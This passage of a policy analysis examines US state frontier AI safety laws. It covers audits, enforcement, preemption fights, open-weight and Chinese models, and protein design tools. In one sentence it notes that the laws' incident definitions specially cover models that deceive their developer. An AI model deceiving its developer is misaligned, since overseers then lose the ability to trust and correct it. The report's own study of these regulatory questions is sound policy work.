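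From 2028, an auditor would examine the change under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor would have access to unredacted material, and so could check whether the company changed the limit before the launch or three days after it. If the change came before the launch, the auditor would have to find that the company had complied, because the audit covers compliance with the Act, and the Act does not treat a limit of 10 points as safer than one of 20.

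Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, when California's law was already in force, and gave one short reason in its changelog. If the policy is also the company's legal framework, that reason might be enough of a justification under the law, which sets no minimum length or standard of evidence.

A company with two documents, as OpenAI has, could put its more demanding promises in the one that the law doesn't treat as its framework, and the state couldn't enforce them as framework commitments. The company would still have to be honest in both, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

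The laws still improve on voluntary promises. Before 2026, a company that quietly ignored its own threshold risked only embarrassment. In California it now risks a lawsuit, and it can't make a material change to the threshold in secret. None of these laws lets a state tell the company that the new threshold is too weak, though the EU's AI Office at least has the power to argue that.

### Who would find a violation

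SB 53 creates no body to inspect a company's tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Anthropic's 11-month classifier failure supports the group's argument. California's law applied for the last few of those months, yet the public learned of the failure only from Anthropic. Whether the failure broke the law depends on what Anthropic had promised about its contractors' platforms in its framework.

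Such a gap also would not count as a "critical safety incident" that a company has to report. The definition requires actual harm, except for models that deceive their developer. It therefore excludes foiled plots, and companies will not have to report near misses to the three states.

California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. Reports to outside evaluators aren't covered, so the protection might not have helped the two OpenAI employees who blame their dismissal on contact with evaluators. New York's final law has no whistleblower section.

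Illinois' audit addresses the problem most directly, and Illinois is the first state to require one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reviews a company's internal controls, including how the company applies them through its contractors, so a careful audit might have caught Anthropic's gap. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic would disqualify the auditor.

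The auditor must have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but does not need to have worked with biologists or chemists. The company can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises. The company then publishes the report with redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so an official who suspected that a biology test was badly designed might be unable to read the relevant pages.

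### Federal attempts to override the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding any of the three laws, though several attempts had come close enough to worry the states.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order doesn't repeal state laws, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has made this objection to every such move, including a policy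 statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026.

Political pressure has worked better than legal argument. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

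In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected to a freeze that long, calling it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

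In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Trahan changed her position on 19 November and proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Ten days later, she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a complete override of state laws less likely than it was in the summer.

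The technology industry argues that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard. That argument is weaker here than for AI law in general, because the three states deliberately copied each other's definitions. A federal law could add more by doing what no state law does, such as setting a minimum chem-bio threshold or giving a federal agency the power to reject the threshold a company sets for itself.

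### Developers below the size limits

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts about its model, such as its release date and intended uses, not a framework or a risk assessment. It also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in these laws apply only to large developers.

These laws impose no duties on a developer whose models are all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations can give serious help with a weapon, and better methods then cut the computing needed for the same ability to a third. Another developer could then train an equally dangerous model with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit.

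California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

### Downloadable models

Safeguards are much harder to maintain once a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen each request, look for suspicious patterns across conversations, close accounts and improve its filters quickly. When someone downloads the model and runs it on their own machine, the developer can't see what they ask, and its filters work only if the user chooses to run them. Users can also retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw their copies if it later discovers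 a dangerous capability.

Publishing weights lets hospitals and laboratories use a model without sending confidential data to another company, and lets independent researchers study it in ways that a hosted product doesn't allow. But it also makes the release decision the main safeguard, so developers have to test the model before release and measure what it could do if someone modified it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, which shows that such testing is feasible.

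The state laws cover such releases, because "deploying" a model includes letting others copy or modify it, but they set no stricter testing standard for these releases. The laws also appear to leave out anyone who retrains a published model, since they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of their own.

Developers of well-known downloadable models have published little chem-bio testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no external chem-bio testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. These companies may have run tests without publishing them, and may have done more since. Mistral, which also publishes weights, has no policy on METR's list, but it signed the EU Code, which obliges it to test any model that the safety chapter covers.

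This gap becomes more serious as downloadable models improve. If one matched the biology capabilities of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI put under stricter safeguards in 2025, it would reach the public without most of those safeguards, no matter what companies with strict policies did.

### Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all Chinese, so the gap in downloadable models overlaps heavily with a gap between countries. No Chinese company joined the White House commitments. Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, and METR's list includes no policy from it.

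The US state laws don't exempt foreign companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would count as a large developer if it trained a model above the computing threshold and offered it in New York. A smaller laboratory might fall below the revenue or computing threshold. Even where a law applies, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

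Safety frameworks also exist outside the West. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, published one that covers biological and chemical misuse, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that safeguards should be strengthened, and "red lines", at which a developer should suspend development or release.

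The laboratory also tested a range of recent models against the framework. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Anthropic had reached a similarly uncertain conclusion about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. The framework shows that a Chinese developer can adopt such a policy, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba and isn't evidence that the leading companies have adopted one.

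### Specialised biological models

The state laws don't cover biological design tools, for two reasons. The laws apply only to models "designed for generality of output", which excludes models that only design proteins, and such models also use far too little computation in training. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the laws' threshold. The EU's rules mostly exclude these tools too. The revoked executive order had a lower threshold for biological models, which would have covered ESM3.

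Lowering the computing limit would bring many university groups whose models pose little danger under these laws, and could still miss a small model trained on especially sensitive data. A better test would be based on a model's training data and what it can design, but that requires the kind of expert judgment that the laws leave to companies.

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins, including David Baker of the University of Washington, published their own voluntary commitments. They agreed to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to help improve that screening.

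The pledge's focus on DNA suppliers makes sense, because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. If suppliers screen orders, they can stop even a customer who has never heard of the pledge, but the screening has to recognise sequences that differ from known threats. The pledge binds only its signatories, and someone planning an attack won't sign it. The pledge also sets no capability threshold and names no test that a design tool must pass before its makers publish it.
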